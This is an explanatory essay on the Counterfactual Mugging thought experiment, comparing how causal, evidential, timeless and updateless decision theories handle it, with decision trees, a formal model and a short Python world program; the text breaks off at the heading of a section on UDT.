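# Counterfactual Mugging and what a careful solution in updateless decision theory must settle

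## The problem and the concepts it needs

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but not everything about its situation. Vladimir Nesov presented it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. A reliable predictor has tossed a coin, the coin has landed against the agent, and the predictor now asks for $100. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 when asked. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether the agent should pay. Much of the interest in the problem comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal that an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned how the coin landed. An agent that follows UDT therefore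 pays.

### Nesov's problem

The predictor goes by the name of Omega. It comes to the agent, reports that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails, and asks for $100. Nothing else in the world will go differently because of the answer. Omega adds that on heads it would have worked out what the agent would do if asked on tails, and would have given the agent $10,000 if the answer was "pay". Tails is therefore the asking branch and heads the reward branch. (Some authors swap the labels.)

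Nesov added several stipulations, each of which rules out an easy way to avoid the problem. The first is that Omega is honest and doesn't twist words, so the toss really happened and the reward really was on offer. Without this stipulation, the sensible response to a stranger with such a story would be to refuse to pay. Some readers doubted the story anyway. When commenters under the post raised the stakes from $100 to human lives, one answered that the agent has more likely gone insane than met Omega.

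The agent also could not commit itself beforehand, because in Nesov's story it first hears of the game after the coin has landed and Omega has announced the result. If it had known about the deal in advance, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for ever refusing Omega. Refusing would then have cost $1,000 and paying only $100, so ordinary self-interest would have led it to pay.

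A postscript deals with two further ways to avoid the problem. One comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If the toss were a quantum event, a version of the agent would collect $10,000 in about half the branches, and an agent who cared about those versions could pay for their sake. Nesov therefore makes the coin deterministic. It lands tails in nearly all branches, so almost no version of the agent gets the reward, and the agent does not care about the remaining branches.

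Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that the deal will be repeated. If Omega came every week, paying today might earn $10,000 next month, so Nesov stipulates that the deal happens only once. It is easy to bring future benefits back in by accident, as one commenter's parallel story did. In the story, two lottery tickets remain, and one of them is worth $10,000. Bob buys one for $100 on behalf of a friend next door who is out, picks the losing ticket, and would like his $100 back. Several readers thought that the friend should pay. But another reader pointed out that the friend will go on living next door to Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in their relationship. Someone who pays Omega has no such relationship to protect.

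The argument for paying begins before the toss. The agent can be disposed to pay or to refuse, and the coin can land either way:

| If asked, the agent | Tails (asking branch) | Heads (reward branch) | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure in the first row is Nesov's sum, 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. The refuser gets nothing in either case, because Omega rewards only those who would have paid. By this calculation, the expected value of being disposed to pay is almost fifty times the $100 paid on tails.

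The argument for refusing starts from the agent's actual situation. The coin has landed tails, so the agent won't receive the $10,000 whatever it does now, and paying would leave it $100 poorer. Nesov grants that paying seems absurd from this position. He gives no verdict in the post, and ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. On LessWrong, "winning" is shorthand for judging a way of deciding by its results, however unreasonable it may look. Both sides can claim to win, because the payer has the higher average over the two outcomes and the refuser has more money in the outcome that occurred.

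Hardly anyone denies that an agent who hears of the deal before the coin toss, and can bind itself to pay, should do so. Much of the debate is about whether that gives an agent who never bound itself any reason to pay.

Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, came up with a similar case at least two years before Nesov. A comment under Nesov's post quotes a 2007 report of it by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran (the commenter's word "reinvents" gets the order wrong). Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar, to whom he may give a penny, or a god. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny to a beggar in the god's place. Korff derived the case from a general rule that one should plan all one's future decisions now, to maximise expected utility as it looks now, and then stick to the plan. Under that rule the traveller gives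 the penny. The case has the same structure as Nesov's, but because the meetings happen daily, a generous traveller will soon meet a god and collect a coin. This makes giving much easier to accept than in Nesov's case, where the stipulations rule out such a later reward.

The conflict can also arise without gods or superhuman predictors. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own losses follow a scoring rule under which he does best by stating his true probability. He sits in another room and cannot see Alice's face, but he reasons well about what sort of player she is.

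Suppose Alice draws a Low card and will play only once. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and she is someone who always hides, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. But if Alice is someone who shows Low cards, Bob will take a hidden card for a High one and say 1, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. Showing Low cards therefore loses 50 cents on average, while always hiding loses 25. The Low card corresponds to Omega's tails. By hiding it, Alice gives up 25 cents so that a version of her with a High card, who does not exist, can save 75. Her "payment" here pays for the ability to keep a secret, which many people find less strange than handing money to Omega.

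### The terms of the debate

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) favors a version of its theory in which the agent chooses among policies instead of single acts. Nesov's agent might observe a request for $100 or the news that the coin came up heads. It has a decision to make only if it is asked for the money, so the two policies to compare are paying if asked and refusing if asked.

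The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns before the observation in question. Here it gives heads and tails 0.5 each. Because Nesov's coin is deterministic, the 0.5 describes what the agent did not know before Omega spoke, rather than a real spread of outcomes. The expected value is still $4,950, but it is calculated from the probabilities the agent assigned before learning how the coin landed.

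*Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Omega asks for money only on tails, so once it has asked, the probability of heads falls to 0 and that of tails rises to 1. The expected value of paying is then 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100. An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, even after observations rule out some of the cases included in that calculation. Such an agent can accept that the coin came up tails, but it uses the observation only to look up which action its policy prescribes, not to reweigh the policies. Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT's advice as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to do.

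Updateless decision theory is usually contrasted with two older theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would cause. Paying would lose the agent $100 without changing how the coin landed, so CDT recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what the agent should expect if it performs the act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, that expectation is also conditional on the agent's observations. After seeing tails, the agent should expect to lose $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so this version of EDT also recommends refusing.

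*Dynamic inconsistency* is preferring one action in advance and another when the moment comes, with no change in basic preferences. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states the opposite ideal as the principle that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable, roughly, if an agent could rationally settle on it in advance, being sure of following it. It is implementable if the agent can rationally carry it out at each point of choice. In Counterfactual Mugging, a plan can be choosable without being implementable, even for an agent that updates by conditional probability, chooses rationally at every step, and knows both things about itself. Before the toss, "pay if asked" beats "refuse if asked" by $4,950. After tails, the updating agent prefers refusing by $100, although its liking for money has not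 changed and it has made no mistake in its probabilities.

### Why Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are easier

Predictors have featured in decision theory since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An answer to the older predictor puzzles does not carry over to Counterfactual Mugging, or at least not without further argument.

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot causally affect their contents. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only B, because doing so is strong evidence that B contains the million. If the 99% accuracy holds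 for both kinds of agent, those who take only B average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to Nesov's case because the agent pays after receiving the benefit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into the city in exchange for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is counted as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing further by paying, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. An agent who can foresee this about itself cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves it behind. If she is equally accurate about honest promises, an agent who would pay expects to lose $10,990, while an agent who would refuse expects to lose $990,000.

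The hitchhiker who has reached the city resembles the agent whom Omega has asked for $100. Both know how things turned out, and neither gains anything further by paying. They differ in how they got there. Drivers take payers to the city but leave refusers in the desert 99 times in 100, so someone who pays the $1,000 on arrival is nearly always alive because of being a payer, and is paying for something already received. Omega asks for the $100 on tails whether or not the agent would pay, so payers and refusers are asked equally often, and once asked, every refuser ends up $100 better off than every payer.

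Counterfactual Mugging takes away the main argument that Yudkowsky and Soares give for one-boxing and for paying the driver, which is that agents who do so end up with more of what they want. They think this argument also strengthens their others. In those two problems, a sceptic can check the claim by looking at how the agents fared. After Nesov's coin lands tails, the same check favours the agents who refuse to pay. The payers come out ahead only if we count the heads outcome, and the two sides disagree about whether to count it. A theory can therefore do well in the older problems and still have no defensible answer to this one.

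Abram Demski calls updatelessness *all-upside* when choosing from the earlier standpoint benefits the agent in the situation it is actually in, and *mixed-upside* when the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in when it decides. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are all-upside, while Counterfactual Mugging is mixed-upside. Demski notes that in mixed-upside cases the claim of a higher expected value is quite subjective, because it depends entirely on the prior. If the prior gives heads a probability *q*, paying is worth $10,000*q* − $100(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Nesov's fair coin easily meets this condition. An updateless agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 0.5% would refuse to pay, and would be right to do so given that prior.

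Demski also observes that one can build decision theories that handle all-upside cases but not mixed-upside ones, and thinks a natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse. So an agent might take one box, pay the driver and refuse to pay Omega without being inconsistent. Anyone arguing that it should also pay Omega needs a reason why $10,000 for a merely possible self should outweigh a real $100.

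### What counts as handwaving

Two readers commenting on Nesov's post treat the description of the problem as more or less settling the matter, but they reach opposite answers. One would "of course" hand over the $100 after checking that Omega is trustworthy. The other sees no reason to pay, because the game is never repeated and the self asked to pay cannot benefit.

Michele Campolo argued in 2020 that the problem's description may not be enough to settle it. His general thesis is that some decision problems can be hard, or even impossible, to solve correctly when certain details of the scenario are missing. He worked mainly with the card game. If someone draws it as a decision tree and advises Alice to minimise her expected loss "from the start", the start could mean the moment before the deal, the moment she settles on a policy, or something else. It is also unclear when an agent may change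 its policy, and why changing a policy should not count as one more action. The idea of a perfect predictor raises further difficulties. Two careful people who fill these gaps differently may reach different answers without either making an error.

Chris Leong, commenting under Campolo's post, agreed that problems like this one need a very close look and that nobody should accept solutions that involve handwaving. Here, a solution involves handwaving if its verdict depends on a step that is neither stated nor defended. The bare sum of $4,950 is an example. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives heads a weight of one half when the agent already knows that the coin came up tails, without a reason why that weight should still govern the choice. The bare reply that paying just loses $100 also skips a step, because it assumes without argument that only the branch the agent can see should count.

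Leong and Campolo agreed on this standard without agreeing on the answer. Their long exchange in the comments ended with each still unpersuaded, and Leong closed it by remarking that each probably thought the other confused. The standard does not favour either verdict. It calls for explicit answers to the following questions, in an order that lets the later ones build on the earlier:

1. What is the formal model of the problem? It has to fix what the agent chooses, when it chooses, and how a payoff on heads can depend on an action that the agent would take only on tails.
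2. What does each decision theory recommend within that model, and by what calculation?
3. Do the usual reasons for paying and for refusing, such as the appeal to what the agent would have committed to in advance, support their conclusions, or do they assume the standpoint that they are supposed to justify?
4. Is there a reason to judge whole policies that does not already presuppose that counterfactual gains count? The leading candidate is the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a variant in which Omega asks for money however the coin lands.
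5. How does Omega arrive at its prediction, and would a different method change what the agent should do?
6. From which prior should the agent judge its policies, and how much of what it has learned should that prior leave out?
7. What becomes of the argument if the coin is a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet worked out, such as a distant digit of π, so that one of the two branches was impossible all along?

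## Writing the problem down as a formal model

The expected value of $4,950 comes from a table with one row for each disposition. An agent disposed to pay receives $10,000 on heads, where it does nothing, because it would have paid on tails. A formal model has to represent where that dependence comes from. Decision theorists have modeled the problem as a tree, as a set of worlds and policies, and as a short computer program. Each model can reproduce the $4,950, but a small, easily missed change can make it give the opposite answer.

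### As a decision tree

A decision tree shows events in order, starting from a node called the root. At a chance node the branches have probabilities, and at a decision node the agent picks a branch. Every path ends at a leaf with a payoff. Campolo (2020), in *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, draws such a tree for the card game and explains how it changes for the coin. In Nesov's problem the root is a chance node with heads and tails at 0.5 each. Tails leads to a decision node, where paying leads to a leaf of −$100 and refusing leads to a leaf of $0. Heads leads straight to a leaf, since the agent has nothing to decide there.

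The payoff at the heads leaf is hard to write as a number because it depends on an action in a different part of the tree. It is $10,000 if the agent pays at the tails node and $0 if it refuses. Campolo calls this dependence the peculiarity of the problem. In an ordinary decision tree, the payoff at a leaf depends only on the path that leads to it, and the path to the heads leaf never passes through the agent's decision.

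The usual method of solving a tree relies on this restriction. The method, backward induction, starts at the leaves and works towards the root, keeping the best branch at each decision node and taking the average at each chance node. In an ordinary tree it is safe to choose separately at each node. The expected value at the root is a weighted sum with one term per branch, and a choice inside one branch changes only that branch's term. In Nesov's tree, a single choice *a* changes both terms:

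EV(*a*) = 0.5 × (payoff on tails, given *a*) + 0.5 × (payoff on heads, given *a*)

At the tails node, backward induction counts only the first term. It compares −$100 with $0 and keeps "refuse". The heads leaf is then worth $0 too, and so is the whole tree. Following each policy from the root and averaging the payoffs instead gives a value of $4,950 for paying. On an ordinary tree, the two methods always give the same best achievable value.

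Campolo links the two methods, both compatible with the tree, to the two intuitions about the problem. Ranking policies from the root supports paying, while starting the comparison at the tails node supports refusing.

We can use game theory to turn this into a proper tree. We add a decision node on the heads side for Omega's simulation of the agent, with $10,000 after "pay" and $0 after "refuse". We then group the two decision nodes into an *information set*, which means that the agent cannot tell them apart and must follow the same rule at both. Now every payoff depends only on its own path, and the best strategy is to pay, for an expected $4,950. But this tree assumes that Omega runs a simulation that cannot tell itself from the real agent, whereas Nesov says only that Omega would have worked out what the agent would do.

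### As worlds, situations and policies

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) takes another route and lets payoffs depend on whole policies from the outset. SUDT stands for simple updateless decision theory, a toy version of UDT meant to spell out mathematics that people were already using informally. A decision problem in SUDT has these parts, filled in here for Nesov's case:

- Ω is the set of possible worlds, and P(ω) is the prior probability of world ω. Here Ω contains heads and tails, with probability 0.5 each.
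- *I* is the set of situations in which the agent may have to decide. A situation includes everything the agent perceives and remembers. Here there is only one, "asked".
- A(*i*) is the set of actions available in situation *i*. Here A(asked) contains "pay" and "refuse".
- Π is the set of policies, and π(*i*) is the action from A(*i*) that policy π prescribes in situation *i*. With one situation and two actions, there are two policies.
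- *o*(ω, π) is the outcome of following policy π in world ω, and *u* gives the utility of each outcome.

The expected utility of a policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(ω) × *u*(*o*(ω, π)), summed over all worlds ω in Ω.

If utility equals dollars, this formula gives Nesov's sum. The heads payoff is no longer a problem because the outcome function takes the whole policy as input, including what the policy prescribes in situations that never arise in that world.

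Fallenstein's own example has much higher stakes. Omega has tossed a biased coin, and it offers the agent a choice only because the coin landed on the side with a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the agent picks the first option, Omega creates a benevolent AI and the future goes very well. If it picks the second, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have predicted the agent's choice and done the reverse. A policy of picking the first option therefore has a 0.001 probability of the good outcome, and a policy of picking the second has a 0.999 probability. SUDT recommends the second, so an agent that follows it knowingly causes the destruction of its own world. Readers who found it easy to give up $100 may find this harder to accept.

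Fallenstein admits that setting the problem up this way hides why anyone might disagree. The formalism doesn't represent the fact that Omega asks the agent for money only if the coin lands one way. The sum includes every world at its prior weight, whatever the agent has observed. This is a substantive assumption, which Fallenstein defends separately by arguing that a version of the agent with no conscious experience can still influence the real world as a computation.

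Readers of the post pointed out two more assumptions. One is that every coin toss has to come before every action, since the agent's actions never create new possible worlds. The model could still handle a second coin that Omega tosses only if the agent pays, but each world would have to specify in advance how that coin would land if tossed.

The other assumption concerns utility, and changing it reverses the verdict. Suppose the agent cares only about what happens in its own world. Once asked to pay, it knows that its own world is the tails world, so it gives every outcome on heads the same utility *c*. Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5*c* and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5*c*. Refusing is better by 50 for any *c*, even though the worlds, probabilities and decision rule are unchanged.

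Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem, and that an agent with these values should favour its own world. But Fallenstein also conceded that in Counterfactual Mugging, giving all heads outcomes the same utility has exactly the same effect as updating, because either way the heads term no longer distinguishes the policies. SUDT's verdict therefore depends on using the agent's ordinary, unadjusted utilities, and that choice needs its own argument. Part of Fallenstein's argument is that the two differ in other problems. When a decision determines whether the agent will exist as a conscious observer at all, the value of *c* affects the choice, and nothing in updating corresponds to *c*.

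### As a computer program

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what became UDT, treats the agent as a decision algorithm S. It receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output, which is its decision. The world is a program that calls S as a subroutine. To work out the consequences of a decision, S traces how the world program would run if S returned one output or another. Dai models Counterfactual Mugging with a short program in the language Python. With heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's story and the wording simplified, it looks like this:

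```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The program starts the agent off with $100. On tails it calls S with the input "tails". If S returns "pay", the balance drops to $0, and otherwise it stays at $100. The program then skips the heads block. On heads it skips the tails block and calls `Omega_Predict`, which works out what S would return if it received the input "tails". If the prediction is "pay", the balance rises to $10,100. If not, it stays at $100. With an accurate predictor, the final balances are:

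| S("tails") returns | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation. The starting balance adds $100 to every cell, so it doesn't affect the comparison as long as the agent values each dollar equally.

Dai assumes that it does, by setting utility equal to the balance. An agent that dislikes risk might instead value money by its logarithm, a common assumption in economics. This agent would refuse to pay if $100 was all it had, because paying would leave it with nothing on tails, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it started with $1,000, it would pay, because a gamble between $900 and $11,000 is worth about $3,146 to it. Neither result depends on whether the agent updates. *the entangled dimensions of decision theory* warns against mixing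 up these issues. When its author asked how to evaluate a probability distribution over outcomes, LessWrong readers often replied with ideas about which distribution to use, or which state of information to choose a policy from.

The program also shows how an agent can take heads into account after seeing tails. Dai's algorithm has no explicit updating step. When S receives an input, it may ignore any program that never calls it with that input and is logically independent of its output. The heads run never calls S with the input "tails", but S cannot ignore it because the output of `Omega_Predict` depends on what S would return.

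Dai does not write out the code for `Omega_Predict` and has the agent estimate how accurate it is. If paying raises the probability that Omega predicts "pay" by *d*, then paying gains 0.5 × $10,000 × *d* on average and costs 0.5 × $100, so paying is better when *d* exceeds 0.01.

### The card game, without a supernatural predictor

In the tree and in Dai's program, the link between tails and heads comes from a predictor whose abilities we have to accept. In the card game Demski and Garrabrant describe, the same link comes from ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Alice draws a High or Low card and may show it, Bob states his probability *p* that it is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

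Bob himself loses (1 − *p*)² if the card is High and *p*² if it is Low. If he really believes that the card is High with probability *q*, his expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on what Bob says, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. So he does best by being truthful, and we can work out his statement from what he knows about Alice.

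Alice has two possible situations, holding a High card and holding a Low one, and two actions in each. This gives her four policies:

| Alice's policy | Bob's *p* when the card is Low | Bob's *p* when the card is High | Alice's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| hides both cards | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.25 |
| shows Low, hides High | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| shows both cards | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |
| hides Low, shows High | 0 | 1 | $0.50 |

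The first two rows are the policies compared earlier. If Alice shows Low cards, it doesn't matter what she does with a High one, because Bob can identify it either way. In the last row, Alice hides her Low card and still loses nothing on it, because Bob knows that she would have shown a High card, so the hidden one must be Low.

The case for hiding also depends less on the prior than the case for paying Omega does. Suppose the deck gives a High card with probability *q*, and both players know this. Alice loses *q*² on average if she hides both cards and *q* if she reveals Low cards. Since *q*² is smaller than *q* whenever *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, hiding is the better policy before the deal.

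Two people could actually play this game. Alice can't dismiss it as a possible trick by Omega, because Bob only states what he believes and offers her no strange bargain. The two intuitions still conflict. Campolo notes that the incentive to hide the card seems to disappear once Alice knows it is Low.

The model must still specify that Bob knows which policy Alice follows, a requirement that is easy to omit. The description "Bob reasons about how people play" is too vague, because it also fits a Bob who knows only that players in general always hide High cards and show Low ones half the time. When this second Bob sees a hidden card, he gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 that it is High, whatever Alice's own policy is. If she hides either card, she loses (2/3)², or about $0.44, every time. If she shows Low cards, she loses nothing on Low and about $0.44 on High, an average of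 about $0.22. Showing Low cards is therefore the better policy for her, even judged before the deal.

### Whether the model assumes the answer

A similar worry came up in the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). Timeless decision theory, like UDT, treats a choice as the output of a computation that may also occur elsewhere, such as inside a predictor. Dai had written a world program for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the same S appeared both as the agent and inside the predictor. Another participant objected that several programs could fit the same story and give different answers. By picking the one in which the prediction varies with the choice, UDT might already assume what it was supposed to determine, namely what depends on the agent's decision.

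The objector's alternative was to put a fixed copy, S1, inside the predictor. S1 is in fact the same as S, but when we suppose that S returns something else, S1 stays as it is. The original example concerned a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, where this change leads the agent to take both. We can make the same change to the program for Counterfactual Mugging by replacing `Omega_Predict(S, "tails")` with `Omega_Predict(S1, "tails")`. The average balances become:

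| | S1 pays | S1 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| S pays | $5,050 | $50 |
| S refuses | $5,100 | $100 |

In both columns, refusing is better by $50, which is the $100 payment weighted by the 0.5 probability of tails. The agent now has a reason to refuse even before the toss. Yet both programs give the same result in every case that can actually happen. Because S1 is a copy of S, either both pay and the average is $5,050, or both refuse and the average is $100. The programs differ only in what *would* happen if S returned something other than what it does return.

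One participant replied that the world program is part of the problem description, and that Dai had merely translated the English faithfully, strange features included. If two translations give the same result for every possible output of the agent, any decent decision theory should treat them alike. Otherwise, the story is underspecified and needs another sentence. The participant later added that the version with S1 is a different story. If S and S1 can differ, Omega is predicting someone else. If they cannot, and S1 is already fixed, the agent has no decision left to make.

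The objector was not satisfied, because the physical facts of the story are fully specified and are the same in both programs. Only the consequences of a choice the agent doesn't make remain open, and working these out is the main job of a decision theory. On this view, the solution is incomplete rather than the problem. The objector agreed that Dai's program was the right one for his example, but wanted a principle that would explain why.

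The reply does rule out some bad models. Nesov's Omega predicts this agent, so a program in which it examines a stranger changes the problem, just as a Bob who knows only how people usually play changes the card game. But a causal decision theorist who uses S1 can accept that Omega predicts this agent correctly and still hold that the prediction would have been wrong if the agent had acted differently. Nesov's description gives Omega's accuracy but doesn't settle whether that is so. A program that includes the link between choice and prediction will correctly calculate that paying earns $4,950 more, and one that leaves it out will correctly calculate that refusing earns $50 more, but both contain a disputed premise.

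Demski and Garrabrant argue that to compare how different agents would do in any decision problem, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, which they say "is most of the work!" Someone writing the problem from outside can define the payoff as a function of the agent, but the agent inside cannot observe any such function.

Later theories have not closed this gap. In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares model a choice by supposing that a fixed computation has a certain output, which is mathematically false for all outputs but one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that they don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under this supposition, though he notes that they flag this as the main open question for their theory. He also asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is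 the kind of agent who chooses a certain way in the problem, which is an ordinary supposition that might be true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise leave suppositions about the outputs of computations, or logical counterfactuals, to future research.

### What a written model must state

A model of Counterfactual Mugging that someone else can check has to state at least the following:

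- **Worlds and probabilities.** The model lists the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, and says whether any chance event can depend on what the agent does.
- **Observations and actions.** It says what the agent has learned when it chooses, and what it can do. If the agent may randomise, the model must also say how Omega treats such agents. Suppose that Omega rewards anyone who is more likely than not to pay. Paying with probability 0.51 is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $51 = $4,974.50, which is more than the $4,950 for always paying.
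- **The link between the branches.** It gives the payoff on heads for each policy, and says which parts of the world vary along with the agent's choice and which stay fixed. A causal decision theorist and a defender of UDT will fill this in differently, so each owes a reason.
- **Values.** It says how much utility the agent gets from each amount of money, and whether outcomes in a branch that the agent knows did not happen count for anything.
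- **The standpoint.** It says whether the agent compares its options by their value at the root or by their value once it has been asked.

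## What each decision theory tells the agent to do

Causal, evidential, timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all advise an agent to maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Yudkowsky and Soares write the common core as a single formula, in which the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*.

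Here *x* is everything the agent has observed, and U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*. The hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did *a*, the outcome would be *o*", and each theory interprets it differently. In Counterfactual Mugging, a theory's recommendation depends on whether the agent still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after Omega announces tails, and on whether Omega's prediction changes when the agent imagines acting differently. The figures below assume that Omega never makes a mistake and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

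### CDT and EDT

Causal decision theory rates paying by

E(*V* | do(ACT = pay), OBS = asked).

*V* is the agent's gain or loss in dollars, and OBS = asked means the agent takes Omega's request into account. The *do* operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, represents an outside intervention that sets the act and changes only what the act causes. The request rules out heads, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT therefore recommends refusing.

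Evidential decision theory (EDT) leaves out the *do* and uses an ordinary conditional expectation, E(*V* | ACT = pay, OBS = asked), so the agent can treat its own act as evidence. Paying is strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment. But the prediction affects the agent's money only on heads, and the agent knows that the coin came up tails. Paying again yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, so EDT also recommends refusing.

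The same thing happens in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes and the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing B full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the agent's choice is no longer evidence about contents it has already seen. EDT, which takes only box B in the ordinary version, therefore takes both boxes here, as CDT does.

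Under both theories, the advice changes if the agent can commit itself early enough. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega scans the agent at some point and bases its prediction on the scan. Before the scan, a CDT agent sees that committing to pay will cause Omega to predict payment. The commitment is worth $4,950, so the agent makes it.

After the scan but before Omega announces the result, CDT recommends refusing again. The agent cannot change a scan that already exists, so it treats Omega's prediction as fixed. Refusing is then better by $50, as in the altered version of Dai's program with a fixed copy of the agent inside the predictor. An EDT agent in the same position still commits to paying, because it treats its commitment as evidence of what the scan showed. It changes its mind only when it hears that the coin came up tails. (The page adds that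 EDT need not regard the two as correlated, although people usually set the problem up that way.)

A CDT or EDT agent that foresees it will refuse to pay would spend up to $4,950 on a contract forcing it to pay, if it could sign early enough. After the coin lands tails, the same agent would spend up to $100 to get out of the contract.

### TDT

The LessWrong discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* defines Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) as deciding as if one decides the outcome of the abstract computation that is one's choice. When a TDT agent imagines acting differently, it therefore imagines the output changing wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working on the same sum. If we imagine one correctly showing a different answer, we should imagine the other showing that answer too.

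This is enough to make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent that imagines taking one box also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, so the million is probably there. We can also draw Counterfactual Mugging as a graph with a node for the output of the agent's computation. Arrows run from this node to the payment on tails and to Omega's prediction. The reward depends on both the prediction and the coin, since Omega pays only if it predicted "pay" and the coin came up heads.

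If a TDT agent updates on hearing that the coin came up tails, it fixes the coin at tails throughout the graph, then compares outputs. Changing the output from "refuse" to "pay" changes Omega's prediction, but the reward also requires heads, so it stays at zero either way. Paying is therefore worth −$100, and TDT refuses. Unlike CDT, TDT includes the link between choice and prediction, but after the update that link no longer affects the agent's money.

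Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory under which the agent pays Omega. One reader, who had been sure that TDT handled the case, was surprised and tried to write up an alternative. It would separate evidence about how the world is structured from evidence about which path the agent has taken through it, then choose the policy that does best over the whole structure. After four hours, the reader reported failing to find a useful formalism.

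Not everyone agrees that TDT refuses. The old LessWrong wiki's page on *Counterfactual Mugging* lists its answer as apparently undefined, and one participant in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* calls the theory underspecified. Another participant argues that TDT ought to pay, and would find it counterintuitive if the mere passage of time stopped a "timeless" agent from winning. By this participant's figures, paying gives the agent's past self an expected utility of $4,950 and its present self −$100, while refusing gives both $0. These figures describe the conflict correctly, but the definition of TDT does not specify which self's expectation counts.

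There is a way to make TDT pay, which the same discussion credits to Nesov. The person setting up the problem can draw the graph by hand so that the heads world remains in it after the update, as something the agent still cares about. An extra arrow then connects the agent's output to Omega's payment in that world. If the payment there has a weight of *w*, paying is worth

−$100 + *w* × $10,000,

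which is positive when *w* exceeds 0.01. With *w* = 1 the agent gains $9,900 by paying, and with *w* = 0.005 it loses $50. Nothing in TDT says what *w* should be, or why there should be such a term at all.

This solution is handwaved because it builds the disputed premise into the graph and then derives the answer from the graph. Whether someone draws the arrow depends on whether they already think counterfactual money counts. The suggestion's proponent on LessWrong granted that TDT doesn't reach this answer naturally, and that the right graph could make TDT agree with any decision UDT makes. A sceptic replied that making one theory copy another by changing what the agent values isn't interesting. The graph could still be part of a real solution, but only with an independent reason for including the heads world and for giving it a particular weight.

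### UDT's first rule

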